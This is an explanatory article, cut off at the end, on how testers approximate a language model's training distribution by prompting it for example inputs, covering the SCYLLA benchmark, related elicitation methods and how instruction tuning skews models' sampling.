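# Approximating a Language Model's Training Distribution by Prompting It for Examples

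## Why testers need familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and why they cannot look them up

A language model is a computer program trained to predict what comes next in a text, using an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. People who test such models often want to know whether a high score reflects a skill that works on any input, or whether the model does well only on inputs much like those in its training documents. They can check by comparing its scores on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. But developers usually keep their training data secret, so testers cannot look up which inputs the documents contain. One workaround is to ask the model for example inputs, treat these as familiar, and build unfamiliar ones from values the model did not produce.

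### What a model learns from

The training distribution is how often different kinds of text or values occur in a model's training data. It is very uneven. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted country names in the training text of OLMo-2, a model family with published training data. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that round numbers, common dates and small integers dominate, while long multi-digit numbers are scarce, so a model has been trained on 20 far more often than on 7,341.

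Developers usually make an assistant in two stages. They first train a model only to predict text, which produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with five more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. The developers then train the base model further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, which produces an instruction-tuned model. This second stage matters a great deal for testing. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), a study of questions about database tables, instruction tuning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 5.14% to 68.22%. Most of a base model's errors on such a test may have little to do with ability, because the model often does not attempt the task.

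### "In-distribution" when the data are most of the web

A test input is in-distribution (ID) if inputs of its kind probably appeared often in the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they probably appeared rarely or never. For a small model trained on one set of labelled photographs, the line between the two is fairly clear, because a tester can hold back some photographs from that set as ID inputs and take OOD inputs from elsewhere. For a model trained on a large part of the web, the line is unclear, and researchers have drawn it in different places.

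The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats inputs as out of distribution (OOD) for a language model when the language, subject area or task changes. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, used a much stricter rule, counting a passage as in distribution (ID) only if they had copied it from the training corpus. Their rule is easy to apply, but it makes a new exam question OOD even if the corpus holds thousands like it. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, thought that true OOD data were hard to define for large language models, so they first trained a small model from scratch on clean, simple stories. They then fed it misspelt words, which they could be nearly certain were OOD because the stories should not have contained them.

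A tester of a commercial model can do neither of these things, which is why the definitions above include the qualifiers "probably" and "of a kind". The exact list 12, 5, 40, 8 may never have appeared anywhere, but it still counts as ID because short lists of small numbers are common. An OOD input is not necessarily unseen either. The number 7,341 surely occurs somewhere on the web, but much less often than 20.

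### Why accuracy alone does not settle it

A model that correctly answers that 24 times 18 is 432 may have seen that problem in training and stored the answer, or it may have learned how to multiply. Memorization means relying on stored answers, or on patterns that hold only for material like the training examples. Generalization means using a procedure that also works on inputs the model has not practised. Testers cannot tell which the model did from the answer 432, or from a score of 95% on a page of such questions.

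Writing new questions is of limited help, because they can still consist of very common parts. Testers also need a second set of questions that are equally hard but made of rarer parts. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models*, reason that accuracy on familiar inputs reflects both memorization and generalization, while accuracy on unfamiliar inputs reflects mainly generalization. They use the drop in accuracy to estimate how much the model relies on memorization. This estimate requires the two sets to be equally hard, because if the rarer questions are harder, some of the drop comes from difficulty rather than memorization.

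### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

The first detailed evidence that this matters came from *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested models from EleutherAI, which had released both the models and their training corpus, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents called the Pile. This let them count how often each whole number of fewer than seven digits occurs in the corpus. They then gave GPT-J-6B, the largest model they tested, arithmetic questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", each preceded by a few solved examples. The first number in each question was below 100 and among the 200 most frequent in the corpus, and the second ran from 1 to 50.

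The researchers now had a frequency and an average accuracy for each first number. They subtracted the mean accuracy for the least frequent tenth of the numbers from the mean for the most frequent tenth. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of the multiplication problems right overall, and the difference was 77.6 percentage points. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right, and the difference was 16.8 points. When the researchers instead ranked questions by how often the first number occurred within a few words of the correct answer, the difference for multiplication rose to 89.9 points. Accuracy also differed between the neighbouring numbers 23 and 24, and was more than 20 points higher on questions that began with 24.

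Even the "rare" numbers in this experiment appeared in the Pile, the model's training data, on the order of millions of times, yet accuracy still differed greatly between more and less frequent numbers. Earlier checks for leaked test questions had mostly looked for long phrases that overlapped with the training data. Razeghi and colleagues argued that such checks miss this effect, since counting single numbers was enough to show it.

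The one clear exception among their eleven sets of questions was converting decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end of the number. With 16 solved examples, the model got every item right, common or rare. So a model can apply a rule equally well to common and rare items when the rule is simple enough, though the researchers acknowledged that they might have counted the wrong thing for this task.

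The study was correlational and made no causal claim. The numbers 10, 20 and 50 are common in text, but they are also easy to multiply by, which could also explain the correlation. Chan and colleagues later tested the effect of frequency directly, on a different task. They trained small models to say which of two countries is larger and varied how evenly the country names occurred in the training text. With natural text, the models at first chose whichever name had appeared more often in training. This bias was much weaker with evened-out text. With natural text, it faded as training went on, but accuracy stayed higher when the right answer was also the more common name.

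### Changing the rules by hand

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 in *Reasoning or Reciting?* They had no information about the models' training data, so they could not count how often anything appeared in it. Instead, they kept the inputs the same and changed the task. For each of 11 tasks, they wrote one or more variants that require the same reasoning under a less common rule. Addition moved from base 10 to bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. A programming task used an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero. In chess, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. They called these variants counterfactual, though a variant only had to be less common than the standard version, not unheard of.

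A model might fail a variant simply because it ignored the new rule. To check for this, the researchers added an easier question that only a model following the rule would get right. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes after a given number in the base being tested. GPT-4's results on two-digit addition, in per cent correct, were:

| Number base | Without a request for steps | With "Let's think step by step" | Check on the rule |
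|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 seems to have understood base 9 well enough to count in it, but it got fewer than a quarter of the sums right when it wasn't asked to work step by step. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Other tasks showed similar drops. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 predicted the output of 73.5% of ordinary Python programs and 24.8% of altered ones. Its accuracy at judging whether a chess opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

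These results don't show that the models were only reciting. On most tasks they beat chance under the new rules, and models that were better at the standard version were usually better at the variant. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They also found that including 16 worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's base-9 accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%. They emphasized the remaining gap, but the improvement seems at least as informative, because a model that had only memorized base-10 sums should not improve that much after seeing 16 base-9 examples.

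The researchers acknowledged two weaknesses in their method. The variants may be inherently harder, because base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 run slightly longer on average. Also, nobody outside the companies could say how rare the variants were in the training data, so the researchers relied on their own judgement to choose "unusual" rules.

Later results are mixed. In a small test in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all ten number puzzles regardless of the number base. But in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.80% to 41.20% on questions whose premises contradicted known facts. Task difficulty seems to matter. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, altered facts did not lower GPT-5.4-Mini's score when it only had to read one cell of a table, but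 they lowered it by 18.92 points on the hardest questions.

### Why the training data are out of reach

Counting, as Razeghi and colleagues did, is the better way to decide what is familiar, but it is not an option for most models. Qi and colleagues named three obstacles in 2024: developers generally do not disclose what their training data contain or in what proportions, the data are vast, and many proprietary models are available only through an interface that takes and returns text.

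Searching a model's training data would be hard even if the data were public. Razeghi and colleagues used a cloud computing service just to count the integers in the Pile. Kirchenbauer and colleagues divided a version of the same corpus into about 3.5 billion passages, and they needed a proprietary search system running on many machines to find the passages nearest to a test question. It is also hard to decide what to count. The string "37" occurs in prices, page numbers and people's ages, so its total count is a poor measure of how often a model has seen 37 in a list to be sorted. A few model families, including OLMo-2, have public training data, which researchers can use to check methods that need fewer resources.

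A tester with only a text interface also cannot examine how the model processes an input, which can sometimes reveal that the input is unusual. Suresh and colleagues could examine the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B, and they found that misspelt prompts activated more internal features than clean ones. For two OpenAI models they had only the text interface, so they could record only the models' answers. When 5% of the words in exam questions contained a typo, the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.26% to 86.45%. This drop shows that the typos hurt performance, but it does not independently measure how unfamiliar the misspelt questions were to the model.

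### Asking the model instead

Testers can still ask the model for examples. A model that has learned to imitate its training text should, when asked for typical inputs, produce common values often and rare ones seldom. Qi and colleagues built the SCYLLA benchmark on this assumption, and it is the main worked example of the method. It covers 20 tasks that need only basic operations on whole numbers, such as finding the smallest number in a list. The assumption isn't safe, because instruction tuning changes what a model writes, but without it testers would have nothing to work with. The procedure has five steps.

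1. Prompt. The tester describes the task to the model and asks for example inputs, thousands of them. These are the elicited examples, and they stand in for familiar data.
2. Split into elements. The tester takes each example apart into its components, such as the single numbers in a list, and notes which values occur and how long the examples are.
3. Build ID inputs. The tester makes the familiar test set from this material, either by keeping the model's examples whole or by recombination, which puts familiar elements together in new arrangements.
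4. Build OOD inputs. The tester chooses a universal set, the full range of allowed values (0 to 9,999 in SCYLLA), and removes every value that occurred among the elicited elements. What remains is the complement set. Numbers from it fill new lists of the same lengths as the familiar ones, so that 12, 5, 40, 8 might have 7341, 2086, 958, 6617 as its counterpart.
5. Filter. The tester discards invalid and duplicate inputs from both sets and keeps an equal number of each, 256 per task in SCYLLA, before running the model on them and comparing its accuracy.

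## Prompting a model for examples it finds familiar

Qi and colleagues published the exact prompts for SCYLLA's first step. This is useful because the wording affects which numbers the model returns and what a tester can conclude from them.

### The three SCYLLA prompts

The prompt for number lists begins "Randomly generate number lists as test inputs for testing a program" and then gives the task's name and description. The rest is mostly formatting rules. The model must put each list in square brackets, use only non-negative whole numbers, and leave out answers and computer code. Lists must not be empty or "too long". The last instruction is to generate as many lists as possible. Two other prompts with similar wording cover the tasks that need a different kind of input.

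| Input requested | SCYLLA tasks that use it | Format example in the prompt | Rule about size |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of numbers | 18, including sorting | One list with four placeholders | Not empty, not too long |
| Pair of lists | 1, finding the longest run of numbers that two lists share | Two lists with two placeholders each | Not empty, not too long |
| Adjacency matrix | 1, finding the shortest round trip through several cities | A table with four rows and four columns | More than three rows, but not too large |

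An adjacency matrix is a square table of distances, with one row and one column for each city. Each distance between two cities appears twice because it is the same in both directions, and the cells for the distance from a city to itself contain zeros. A table for four cities therefore has 16 cells but only six distances between cities. A tester who treated every cell as an element would count each of those distances twice, and a quarter of the elements would be zeros.

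Eight of the list tasks also need one or two extra numbers. For instance, finding two numbers that add up to a target requires both a list and a target. The prompt elicits only lists, so the targets have to come from somewhere else, and the examples give no direct evidence about which targets are common.

### What the models wrote

Qi and colleagues typically collected at least 10,000 inputs per task, containing around 100,000 elements. Most elements were between 0 and 100, and inputs were usually 4 to 16 elements long.

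They illustrated this with Mistral 7B v0.3, a small open model, on the task of finding the longest increasing subsequence, which means deleting as few numbers as possible from a list so that the rest are in increasing order. Their chart shows how often the model wrote each value, from the most frequent down, until the values account for 90% of all elements. It leaves out the other 10%, which in a pool of 100,000 elements would be 10,000 numbers, possibly spread over many values that the model wrote only a few times each.

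The researchers also tested models on examples the models had supplied themselves. The Qwen 1.5 models, for instance, were tested on inputs they had generated. This makes sense because different models have different training data, but two models may then answer different questions. If one tends to write shorter lists, it may get an easier test.

### Recording the elements and lengths

The procedure for turning replies into a pool of elements is simple:

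```
pool = []
while pool has fewer than 10,000 lists:
    reply = model(prompt)
    for each list in square brackets in reply:
        add the list to pool

elements = every number in every list, including repeats
values   = the distinct numbers in elements
counts   = how many times each value occurs in elements
lengths  = the length of every list in pool
```

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) released their code as *SCYLLA*, which includes an example script that runs the whole pipeline, from this step to the final test.

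Suppose that a model has written only three lists:

- [12, 45, 7, 89]
- [23, 56, 12, 78, 34]
- [5, 10, 15, 20]

The lengths are 4, 5 and 4, so this toy pool has 13 elements. The number 12 occurs twice, so there are only 12 distinct values. It makes up 2/13 of the pool, or about 15%, and each of the other values makes up 1/13, or about 8%.

Three lists are far too few for a real test. All 12 values are below 100, so the pool lacks 88 of the whole numbers from 0 to 99, and most of those are surely as familiar to the model as 23 or 56. A larger pool makes such omissions less likely. Suppose a model writes a certain value once in every 10,000 numbers on average, and each number is an independent draw. The chance that the value never appears among n numbers is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is 99.9% for the 13 numbers in the toy pool and about 0.005% for 100,000 numbers. A value that the model writes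 only once in 100,000 numbers would still be absent from a pool of that size 37% of the time.

If a value doesn't appear in a SCYLLA-sized pool, the model probably writes it very rarely in response to this prompt. Its absence doesn't show that the value is also rare in the training data.

### Random test inputs and familiar inputs

SCYLLA prompts the model to generate lists "randomly" for testing a program. The prompts contain no mention of training data or request for typical or familiar examples. Treating the results as familiar therefore requires an assumption about how models respond to such prompts.

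Let q(v) be the share of elements in the pool that equal v, so that q(12) is 2/13 in the toy pool. Let p(v) be the same share among all the lists of this kind in the model's training data. A tester can calculate q but not p. SCYLLA only requires the values in the pool to be generally more common in the training data than the values outside it, which is a weaker assumption than q and p being equal.

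For whole numbers, this is plausible without prompting a model, since a tester could have guessed that numbers up to 100 were familiar. The tester can use each model's examples to check that guess and to find typical lengths. The examples would be more useful for inputs such as recipes or chess openings, where it is harder to guess which elements are common.

The wording of the prompt can still make the pool differ from the training data. A model that followed the word "randomly" perfectly would write every allowed number equally often, and the counts would then contain no information about training. The method has a chance of working because models are poor at producing random numbers and favour some over others. Mentioning a program probably also matters. Programmers often test their code on unusual inputs, such as a list in which every number is the same, so a model that has learned from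 their tests may include such lists more often than they occur elsewhere.

The lengths are even harder to interpret. The instruction to avoid long lists rules out some lengths directly. The format example for number lists contains four placeholders, and four is also the lower end of the usual range of lengths. The model may have copied the example, as models often do, though the match could be a coincidence. A tester could check by rerunning the prompt with seven placeholders. It would also be worth varying the rest of the wording, for instance by replacing "randomly generate" with a request for lists from a programming textbook. If the values and lengths stayed roughly the same, they would be less likely to result from the wording of one prompt.

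### Many examples in one reply, or one per call

SCYLLA asks for as many examples as possible in each reply. The alternative is to ask for a single example thousands of times, each time in a new conversation.

The two approaches sample from different distributions, because a language model takes into account everything it has already written. If c is the prompt and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the first three lists, the probability of getting them in one reply is:

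P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × P(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂)

With one list per call, it is:

P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c) × P(x₃ | c)

When a model writes many lists in a single reply, the earlier lists can make the later ones more repetitive or more varied. After writing [5, 10, 15, 20], a model might continue with [10, 20, 30, 40] and repeat the same accidental pattern for the rest of the reply. Or it might avoid numbers it has already used, which would make the pool more varied than the model's first choices. In both cases the lists are not independent, so 10,000 lists from a few hundred replies contain less information than 10,000 separate draws would, and the calculation above for missing values is too optimistic.

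Separate calls remove this dependence but can produce very little variety. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes two ways in which a model can respond to an open-ended prompt such as "Think of a food". It may spread its probability over many foods, or it may in effect settle on one, such as haggis or pizza, before it writes the first word. To see which topics came up, the researchers generated 50 separate completions for each of eight such prompts, using both a base model and an instruction-tuned one at temperature 1. At this setting, a model picks each next word according to its own probabilities, while at lower temperatures it picks the most probable words more often.

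If a model nearly always answers with [12, 45, 7, 89], 10,000 separate calls will return that list thousands of times. The counts would accurately describe what the model writes in reply to the prompt, but a tester would learn little from them about the many other lists that are common in its training data. The tester could try both approaches on the same model and compare the counts before choosing one.

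### Asking for rows of a known table

A tester can name a particular source instead of asking for examples of a general kind. Many small datasets, such as a passenger list from the Titanic, are available on the web as plain text files, and a model's training data may well include them. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to produce rows from such datasets.

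They prompted the models with a table's name and column headings, preceded by example rows from other well-known tables. The examples showed what a reply should look like without revealing any rows from the table being tested. They called this zero-knowledge prompting. For the California Housing dataset, a model would reply with a location, the median age of the houses, and values for the other columns.

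The researchers drew 1,000 rows per table at a temperature of 0.7 and compared them with the real data. The average age of a Titanic passenger was 30.3 in the real data and 28.8 in the generated rows, a small but statistically significant difference. They also checked correlations between columns, which a model could not reproduce just by generating plausible values for each column separately. The generated rows matched the real correlations very well for the Titanic and California Housing tables, but not for two others, including one from the credit-scoring company FICO. At very low temperatures, the California Housing rows clustered around the most common values. As the temperature rose, the rows became more varied and more realistic, until some of them fell outside the range of the real data.

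California Housing is an especially helpful case because the researchers found no evidence that the models had memorized rows from the middle of the file. The models could continue the file's opening rows, but otherwise they seem to have produced new rows with about the right statistics. A tester using SCYLLA's method would want new rows, since recited examples would include only the fragments a model has memorized.

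The results also suggest that asking a model for examples works better than asking it what it was trained on. In an ordinary conversation, GPT-4 replied that it did not know the column names of the FICO table because it had never seen the data. With the zero-knowledge prompt, both models produced the names.

Recitation may be more of a problem for other tables and models. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *Elephants Never Forget*, reported that GPT-4 could consistently reproduce the whole of Iris, a famous table of flower measurements. Most of the five open models they also tested could continue the first rows of the popular tables, but except for Iris, there was usually no evidence that they had memorized the rest. The opening rows appear in many tutorials, so these models might repeatedly return the top of the file when asked for rows.

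If a tester asks the model for a named table, they can compare the output with the original, which they can't do with a general request. But this only works for material well known enough to have a name. For example, nobody can name the sources from which a model learned what a list to be sorted looks like.

### Letting the model write the user's message

*MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) gets examples from an instruction-tuned model without asking for them. Such a model normally receives each conversation in a fixed format called a chat template, which marks where the user's message starts and ends. *MAGPIE* gives the model only the part of the template that comes before the user's message. Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, it then writes a message a user might send.

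They repeated this with two versions of Llama 3, starting afresh each time, and collected 4 million messages. The smaller version generated 3 million of them in 1.55 hours on four graphics processors. At that rate, 10,000 messages would take about 19 seconds, so collecting one example per call need not take long if the tester can run the model directly.

Magpie probably draws mainly on instruction-tuning conversations rather than web text. More than half of the messages from the larger version asked for information, followed by requests for creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. Xu and colleagues noted that this mix resembles what real users ask for.

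It is not obvious why the method works so well. Developers often train a model to predict only the assistant's side of a conversation, so it gets no direct practice at writing the user's side. Magpie still produced good messages from models trained this way. The researchers hypothesize that these models retain an implicit memory of the kinds of instructions in their training data, but they left this for future research. If they are right, the messages are good evidence of what the training conversations contained. A model may instead combine general knowledge from web text with a few cues from the template, in which case the messages would be realistic without being close to the training conversations.

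Lists of numbers would rarely turn up by chance, but Xu and colleagues showed how to steer the output with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. When they described the assistant as a mathematics chatbot, the model wrote mathematical questions. A tester could describe an assistant that sorts lists and then extract the lists from the messages the model writes. A user might plausibly want to sort these lists, and the prompt would not need to mention random numbers or test inputs. However, the tester must be able to control the exact text that the model receives. Companies that offer a model only through a chat interface usually add the template themselves, which rules out the method for many models whose training data are secret.

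### Starting with almost no prompt

In principle, the most direct way to sample from what a model has learned is to let a base model generate text without a prompt, so that no request distorts the result. If the model imitated its training text perfectly and the tester sampled at temperature 1, it would produce each kind of document about as often as that kind occurred in the data.

The drawback is that hardly any of the output would be useful for a particular task. If one document in 100,000 contained a list of numbers to be sorted, a tester who wanted 10,000 such lists would need to generate about a billion documents. Giving the base model the first line of a page of sorting exercises and letting it continue would be more practical, but the choice of first line would influence the lists, just as the wording of a prompt does.

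In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) tested nearly empty prompts on a large scale. They wrote 36 very short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark, and gave them without a chat template to 16 open models, all instruction-tuned or reasoning models. Each model generated 16,000 texts at temperature 1.

The texts covered a wide range of subjects, but the mix differed among the four model families. Programming and mathematics made up 27.1% and 24.6% of the output from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models. The Llama models wrote literary text most often, at 9.1%. DeepSeek models produced religious text more often than the others, though only 4.6% of the time. Qwen models wrote many multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspected that Qwen's developers had used a lot of them in training. Models from the same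 family usually had similar mixtures of topics. The two sizes of GPT-OSS, for example, scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical. This fits the idea that the output reflects training, since models in a family tend to share much of their data.

Some results fit that idea less well. When DeepSeek models wrote about programming, the most prominent topic was Fortran, a language from the 1950s. It seems very unlikely that Fortran is the most common programming language in their training data. How often a model family writes about a topic may therefore depend on something other than how often the topic occurs in the data.

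Another problem is that a model may rarely write about a subject it knows. The GPT-OSS models wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, yet Kwon and Zou noted that they are not necessarily worse than other models on legal questions. A tester who judged familiarity from these texts would have classed law as unfamiliar, even though the models can evidently use legal knowledge when asked. SCYLLA's narrower prompts reduce this risk because a model that has to write number lists cannot avoid numbers altogether, but it can still leave out particular numbers that it handles well.

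Kwon and Zou left out the chat template because it changed the output so much. When they put "Let's think step by step." inside a template, models often gave a short reply asking what the user wanted to think through. An explicit invitation to write freely avoids this problem but also affects the output. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), researchers told 20 models to write about anything they wanted, in any format, and collected 20 essays from each. The models tended to return to the same abstract keywords. When the researchers gave the same instruction to models that could also run programs and search the web, frequent subjects included the Mandelbrot set, the Game of Life and NASA missions. These subjects are popular among programmers but can't make up more than a tiny part of the web. The models seem to have chosen subjects that would be interesting to write about, rather than those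 most common in their training data.

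## How instruction tuning and poor sampling distort the examples

Elicited examples can reflect a model's training data only if the model's replies follow the frequencies it has learned. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that an instruction-tuned model's replies often don't follow given frequencies even when the prompt states them. The model may correctly describe how often each answer should occur, then give the same answer in nearly every call.

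### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The usual measure in these experiments is total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they have no outcome in common. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the model answers A in every call. The difference is 0.30 for A and 0.30 for B, so the distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. The distance is only 0.30 even though the model's answers never vary. If it had always answered B, the distance would have been 0.70.

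Even a perfect sampler rarely gets a distance of exactly 0, because of chance. With 200 draws from a 70/30 target, the distance averages about 0.03. With 200 draws from 100 equally likely numbers, it averages about 0.27, since each number comes up twice on average but many come up once, four times or never. A tester who compares two pools of numbers therefore needs to know how large a distance chance alone would produce.

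### The same answer in almost every call

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied models as stand-ins for survey respondents, a use that treats each call as a random draw. They gave GPT-4o a target distribution in the prompt and asked for one answer per call, with 200 calls per condition at temperature 1. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, it answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times, so it evidently used the instruction only to pick the more likely answer. When they asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, it always answered 1.

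They also asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 without giving any other target. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. Told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. Five other models had favourites too:

| Model | Favourite number | Share of 200 calls | Different numbers produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
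| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

A perfect sampler choosing from 100 numbers would produce about 87 different ones in 200 calls. GPT-5.4 came closest, but the other models would be nearly useless to a tester who collected one number per call. A tester using Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way would conclude that the number 47 was the only one familiar to the model.

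The favourites are also poor evidence about training frequencies. The numbers 42, 47, 53 and 73 are very unlikely to be more common in text than 1, 2 and 10. The models may have learned which numbers people tend to give when asked for a random one, a much narrower pattern than how often numbers occur in general.

Raising the temperature helps little. When the prompt gave GPT-4o the 70/30 target, its top two answers, A and B, differed by 14.75 in log-probability, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. A 70/30 split needs a difference of only ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Reaching it would require a temperature of about 17 (14.75/0.85), but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

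### Base models and instruction-tuned models

To find out whether instruction tuning was responsible, Jang and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions in three families. They used five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and three distributions over the numbers 1 to 5. The average distances were:

| Family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
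| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A model that always gave the most likely answer would have an average distance of 0.54 from these targets, so the instruction-tuned Qwen model's answers varied almost as little as possible. The base models did better but were still unreliable, each missing two of the five targets by more than 0.20. On the 70/30 target, however, the instruction-tuned Llama model came closer than its base model, with a distance of 0.02 against 0.15.

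The OLMo-2 developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training, which let the researchers track the change in more detail. The base model's average distance was 0.236. It rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, to 0.411 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. More training does not always increase the distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen base model trained further on trillions of words and symbols that were not instructions, had an average distance of 0.168, slightly lower than the Qwen base model's.

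The base models received three worked examples in the prompt and the instruction-tuned models received none, but this is unlikely to explain the difference in their results. In a further experiment, the researchers calculated how instruction tuning had changed the Qwen model's weights, then added different fractions of that change to the base model while keeping the prompt the same. The distance rose from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 when they added 1.25 times the change. They tested matched pairs only among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in much larger models is less certain.

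### Why tuning favours typical answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Verbalized Sampling* that this happens partly because the people who rate answers for training prefer familiar, predictable text, even when the alternatives are equally good. They checked this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to score an answer as more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability.

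They then worked out what this preference does in training. Let α be the extra reward for typical text, and let β be the strength of the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the base model. Among answers of equal quality, the tuned model's ideal probabilities are:

P_tuned(y) ∝ P_base(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates differences in the base model's probabilities. If the base model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, γ = 2 changes them to about 84% and 16%, and γ = 5 changes them to about 99% and 1%.

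If this were the only distortion, it would be a fairly small problem for SCYLLA, which needs only a rough ordering of common and rare values. The order would stay the same, so the pool would keep the values that the base model gave most often in reply to the same prompt. The main harm would be that moderately common values moved from the pool to the complement set.

However, raters' preferences can't be the only cause. Mistral's developers described their model as tuned on example answers without learning from human preferences, yet it also became much worse at sampling. In Zhang and colleagues' own measurements, a base model had a diversity score of 45.4% on a poetry task. With ordinary prompts, the score was 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after training on preferences, so most of the loss came before the preference training. Reinforcement learning itself may also contribute.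 As *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, it rewards a model for making high-scoring answers very probable, rather than for matching how often answers occur in a body of text.

The missing values matter more when the tester's universal set is small. SCYLLA allows whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. If the pool contained only half of the numbers below 100, the complement set would have about 9,950 values, and the 50 familiar numbers missing from the pool would make up 0.5% of it. With a universal set of 0 to 199, they would make up a third of the complement set, and a list of ten numbers from it would usually include several of them.

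### Many answers in one reply

SCYLLA asks for many lists per reply, so the single-answer results don't apply to it directly. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did far better when it could show a whole distribution at once. They tried ten kinds of prompt on the five targets:

| Request | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| One answer per call, plain prompt | 0.52 |
| One answer per call, best of seven modified prompts | 0.43 |
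| 20 answers in one reply | 0.03 |
| Probabilities in one reply | 0.03 |

The prompt modifications included telling GPT-4o about its bias and giving it a sampling procedure to follow step by step. In the last row, the model only stated the probabilities, and an ordinary program then drew the samples. The researchers repeated the request for 20 answers with five other models, and the distance never exceeded 0.05 on any target.

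Longer lists match the targets more closely, because a list needs enough answers to show the right proportions. On four of the targets, the distances ranged from 0.30 to 0.60 when GPT-4o listed only one answer. With five answers, they were all 0.20 or lower, and with ten they were at most 0.05.

But those 20 answers are not 20 random draws. When the researchers requested each list ten times, the answers came in nearly the same order every time. For the fair coin, GPT-4o mostly alternated heads and tails, in effect describing the distribution in the form of a list. A tester may therefore learn very little from a second reply to the same prompt.

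The bigger problem is that the prompts in this experiment stated the correct frequencies. GPT-4o only had to turn "70% A and 30% B" into 14 As and 6 Bs. SCYLLA's prompt asks for random test inputs without giving frequencies, so a model would have to supply them from what it learned in training. GPT-4o's success at copying stated proportions is no evidence that it can do this. Zhang and colleagues also argue that when a prompt asks for a plain list, a model tends towards a uniform one, in which related items appear about equally often. In that case, the pool could contain the right values but give little indication of which are most common.

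An experiment on opinion surveys by Jang and colleagues comes closer to the tester's situation. They asked GPT-4o 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, without telling it how people had answered. When they gave it 100 descriptions of people and asked for one answer from each, the combined answers were an average distance of 0.46 from the real results. The distance fell to 0.22 when they asked once for the overall percentages. So the model had some knowledge of frequencies that wasn't in the prompt, and asking for them directly brought out more of it. That knowledge could have come from text about polls, though, and there is much less text about how often 37 appears in lists that people want to sort.

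### Batches of a thousand numbers

Longer replies cause other problems. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for samples from 15 standard statistical distributions, such as the bell curve. They requested 1,000 numbers in one reply, and also one number in each of 1,000 separate calls. They then tested statistically whether the numbers could plausibly have come from the requested distribution.

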